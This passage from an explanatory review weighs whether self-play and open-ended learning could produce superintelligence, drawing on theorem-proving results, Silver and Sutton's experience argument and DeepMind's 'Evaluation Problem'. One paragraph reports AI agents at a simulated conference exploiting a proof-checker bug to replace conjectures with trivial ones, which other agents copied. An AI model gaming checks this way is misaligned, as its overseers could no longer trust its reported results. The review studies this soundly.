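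Learning more theorems may also be worth little, because a prover could learn endless variations on one piece of arithmetic, just as the Conjecturer without a Guide could keep producing chains of "or". Chen and Li therefore propose counting the theorems within a few links of those the prover knows. Two provers that each know six theorems would score differently if one knew six close neighbours and the other knew theorems from two separate areas. Chen and Li's improved conjecturer chooses new theorems to increase this count. Exponential growth in their model is compatible with SGS's ceiling, because the model counts every theorem a prover could learn, while SGS measures progress on a fixed list.

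### General models overtake specialised provers

By late 2026, the strongest results in Lean came from general-purpose language models. Moalla and colleagues gave such models tools for searching Mathlib, Lean's main library of proved theorems, and let them revise each proof until Lean accepted it or the budget ran out. GPT-5.5 solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench. STP had solved 8 of 644 in early 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO and settled eight of 236 research problems listed as open.

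DeepSeek V4 Flash matched AlphaProof's score of 50 on 100 research conjectures that people had already solved, at an estimated cost of under $0.30 per problem. A specialised prover's plateau is therefore a poor guide to what language models in general can prove. But Moalla and colleagues didn't train the models further, so their results don't show whether self-play would have improved them.

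## Whether self-play can lead to general superintelligence

The systems described so far got better at a game, a kind of simulated world, or a few kinds of mathematics, programming and reasoning problems. Superintelligence would have to be far more general. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require it to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They suggest imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. AlphaGo does not qualify because it is superhuman only at Go.

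For self-play to produce such a system, four things would have to be true:

- Learners can keep improving without meeting a ceiling, or the ceiling lies far above human ability.
- What they learn is useful outside the game they trained on.
- Something can judge the results cheaply and reliably.
- Opponents or environments keep supplying new kinds of challenge.

### Whether learning from experience has a ceiling

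David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that language models are limited to what people already know because they learn mostly from human data. An agent that acts and observes the results produces its own data, and can produce more for as long as it runs. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, Silver and Sutton predict that experience will become the main source of improvement and eventually far exceed the supply of human data. Their agents would keep learning for months or years, using internal simulations called world models to predict the consequences of actions.

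Silver told Wired that human data was like a fossil fuel that had provided a shortcut, while systems that learn for themselves were like a renewable source that can go on learning forever (quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*).

Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment in Europe to date. By September it had hired six people with the title of cofounder. Three of them, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked on AlphaStar, and Czarnecki also led the spinning-top study. The company will use Google Cloud with Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors,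 according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Folha de Pernambuco described it in April as working in secrecy. It does not appear to have published any research results, so the evidence for its approach still comes mainly from earlier systems such as AlphaZero.

The main objection is that an agent can run out of new experience. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) point out that reinforcement learning agents in small, unchanging worlds settle into repeating the same actions in the same situations. The agents then produce no new data and stop learning.

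Sutton answers this with what he calls the "big world hypothesis". Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, which introduces an interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, summarises it as the claim that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's understanding is therefore always an approximation that needs updating, so there is always more to learn. Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake".

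If they are right, an agent learning from the real world would not soon reach a limit on what it can learn, but one training by self-play in a simulator might, because a simulator is a much smaller world. Learning from the real world is slower, though. A simulator can run many games at once, but an agent that studies chemistry has to wait for reactions to finish. Genewein and colleagues warn that this could limit progress to the speed of experiments, however fast the computers are.

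Silver and Sutton's argument also doesn't depend on opponents. Self-play is one way for an agent to get experience, but the argument would apply equally well to an agent that learned only by running experiments.

### From one game to general ability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* gives a more detailed argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level no person can match, so it must find solutions that people have not found.
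2. People and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a superintelligence must be capable of it too.
3. A model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended, because an observer who had learned to predict the data would eventually find nothing new in what the model produced.
4. Collecting a bigger dataset in advance is unlikely to solve this. Each discovery depends on what came before it, and people seldom keep a full record of how they arrived at their ideas.
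5. The system must therefore gather data as it goes, by proposing ideas, testing them against evidence and building on the results, as scientists do.

Self-play already does something like the last step within a game. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human players, but they write that self-play of this kind "cannot by itself" discover science or technology that combines ideas from different fields. The rules of Go keep the search manageable, and people find the results interesting largely because people invented the game. Hughes and colleagues also see a limit in more varied worlds. AdA is the successor to the XLand agents, and the novelty of its abilities began to level off after about a month of training because of the limited range of tasks and the size of its network.

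They propose combining open-ended learning with foundation models, large models trained on broad data, such as language models. Such a model can suggest interesting tasks, as in OMNI, vary existing solutions and choose which results to pursue. This largely avoids the problem of transferring skills from a game, because general knowledge comes from human data and the open-ended process has to add only what people don't yet know. In 2024 they thought only a few steps might remain.

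The argument is weakest where it moves from finding new solutions to finding them without end. A system that surpassed every human expert at every existing task and then stopped improving would still be superhuman, just as a Go program far above the best human player would be if it stopped improving. Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only for a limited time, such as AdA, and a superintelligence might need to be open-ended only until it surpasses human experts. Even if open-endedness is necessary, it may not be sufficient. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that an open-ended system exploring all of mathematics might get lost in obscure theorems, much as Self-Guided Self-Play drifted into chains of "or" without its Guide. They propose keeping people involved, or having a model steer the search in their place.

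It is also less accurate than it was to describe foundation models as products of a fixed dataset. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often use reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, have begun to use as much computation as the first stage or more.

They raise another doubt about generality, which they call the "abstraction barrier". A model trained on human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. They imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but only on science from before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that this model could derive general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation or the tools of calculus.

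AlphaGo Zero used no human games and still found corner sequences that people had not known, but it worked entirely within the rules of Go, which people had supplied. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between exploring an existing space of ideas and creating a new one. They class AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol as exploration, whereas inventing a new type of game would be creation. They respond that even if the barrier holds each AI system near human level, millions of such systems working together might still outperform any human organisation.

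### Judging results beyond human ability

Genewein and colleagues consider four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computing power, more data and larger models; new kinds of algorithm; large groups of AI systems working together; and AI that speeds up AI research or otherwise improves itself. They list autocurricula among the weak forms of self-improvement that are arguably already at work, and see self-play mainly as a way to make training data when human text runs short, not as a separate route. A model produces answers, a search or extra thinking time improves them, and the next model trains on the improved versions. AlphaZero worked this way, keeping the same network design and learning method throughout.

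The report gives more weight to interaction among agents, which is one of the four routes. Most of the gains it describes on that route come from cooperation. Agents divide up a problem, specialise, and pass results to one another, as people do in a company or a research field. The report also discusses markets of competing agents, but training against an opponent plays only a small part. It gives no probabilities for the routes and treats the size of each obstacle as an open question.

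A self-improvement loop needs feedback on which of its answers are better. In Go, the rules provide this feedback. Genewein and colleagues call the problem of providing it for general intelligence the "Evaluation Problem". The feedback has to cover very different abilities, keep working when no person can judge the answers, and arrive quickly enough to train on. They warn that without it, self-improvement may stall or degenerate.

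Even formal mathematics is not entirely safe from cheating. In a reported 2026 experiment, AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. A proof checker's logic may be sound while the software around it has gaps that agents under pressure to succeed may find.

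One remedy they suggest is competition. A zero-sum contest produces a winner however strong the players are, so it needs no human judge, and chess programs are already rated this way. KataGo shows how much such a rating can miss. Many valuable abilities, such as cooperating with people, also aren't a matter of beating someone. Another suggestion is to give AI systems open-ended goals such as advancing science, but the feedback would then be rare and slow. Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from measurements of the world. For example, an agent that helps someone get fit could learn from the person's heart rate and sleep. This gives the agent an outside check, but someone still has to choose measurements that the agent can't improve without achieving what the person wanted.

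The difficulty of judging open-ended work is also relevant to the 2025 remark by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that language models had no equivalent of self-play. Taken literally, this is no longer true. *SPIRAL* (Liu, 2025), which uses zero-sum games, first appeared on 30 June 2025 and was revised in March 2026. Absolute Zero, R-Zero and self-play for software repair also appeared in 2025, and SCOPE and Self-Guided Self-Play followed in 2026.

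It is less clear whether any of these systems is equivalent to AlphaGo Zero in the ways that matter for superintelligence. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, while these systems start from a model already trained on a vast amount of human text. Most have also been shown to improve over only a few rounds, and Self-Guided Self-Play, which ran much longer, used a proof checker.

### Whether rivals supply enough variety

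Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues doubt that contests between two sides can keep producing new challenges. One of them, Joel Leibo, also led the 2019 paper on autocurricula, and their argument develops a concern raised in that paper that competition might not generate enough variety. They agree that an arms race helps a learner at first, because it supplies rivals of similar ability.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that in two-player zero-sum games, the range of useful strategies shrinks as skill increases, as in the upper part of the spinning top that Czarnecki and colleagues described, so skilled players encounter little that is new in each other's play. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that "compounding innovation", in which each invention creates openings for further ones, seems possible only outside such games.

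They suggest several sources of variety that a two-player contest lacks:

- **Population pressure.** When a group grows and resources run short, individuals gain by finding resources that nobody else is using. In one method based on this idea, the size of each subpopulation of learners depends on how well it does, which pushes agents away from mediocre habits.
- **Lasting relationships.** Agents that recognise one another can return favours, which makes it worthwhile to cheat, then to detect cheats, and then to avoid detection.
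- **Imitation.** Agents can copy a useful skill from others without having to discover it again.
- **Groups that act as units.** Cells formed animals, and people formed societies. A group can change the incentives of its members so that they specialise or cooperate, and can then compete with other groups.

The argument about two-player games applies more strongly to variety than to skill. AlphaGo Zero kept improving for weeks in such a game, and the evidence that strategies narrow near the top was weakest for large games. A shrinking range of strategies is a more serious problem for anyone hoping a game will produce general intelligence, because a player can keep getting better at Go without meeting a new kind of problem. A defender of self-play could also change the game, as POET and XLand did, instead of adding players.

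A harder objection for Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, which they acknowledge, is that progress has also stalled in richer social settings. Simulated groups usually settle into a fixed or repeating pattern, and current multi-agent methods still fail to produce compounding innovation. Imitation can even reduce innovation, because imitators avoid the effort of inventing. Their best example of progress beyond two-player contests is the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances. A program reached human level in the game, but it needed a language model trained on human language as well as game-playing methods.

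Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues reply that each of these mechanisms gets stuck on its own, and that human culture arose from several of them working together at different scales. For example, when a group is trapped in a bad equilibrium, no member gains by changing its behaviour alone, but a group that competes with other groups has a reason to get all its members to change at once. Researchers have built learners that set the incentives of other learners in this way. But Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe collective methods in general as brittle and poor at handling new situations. They think researchers must understand how the different scales interact before machines can use social learning to keep generating new data.
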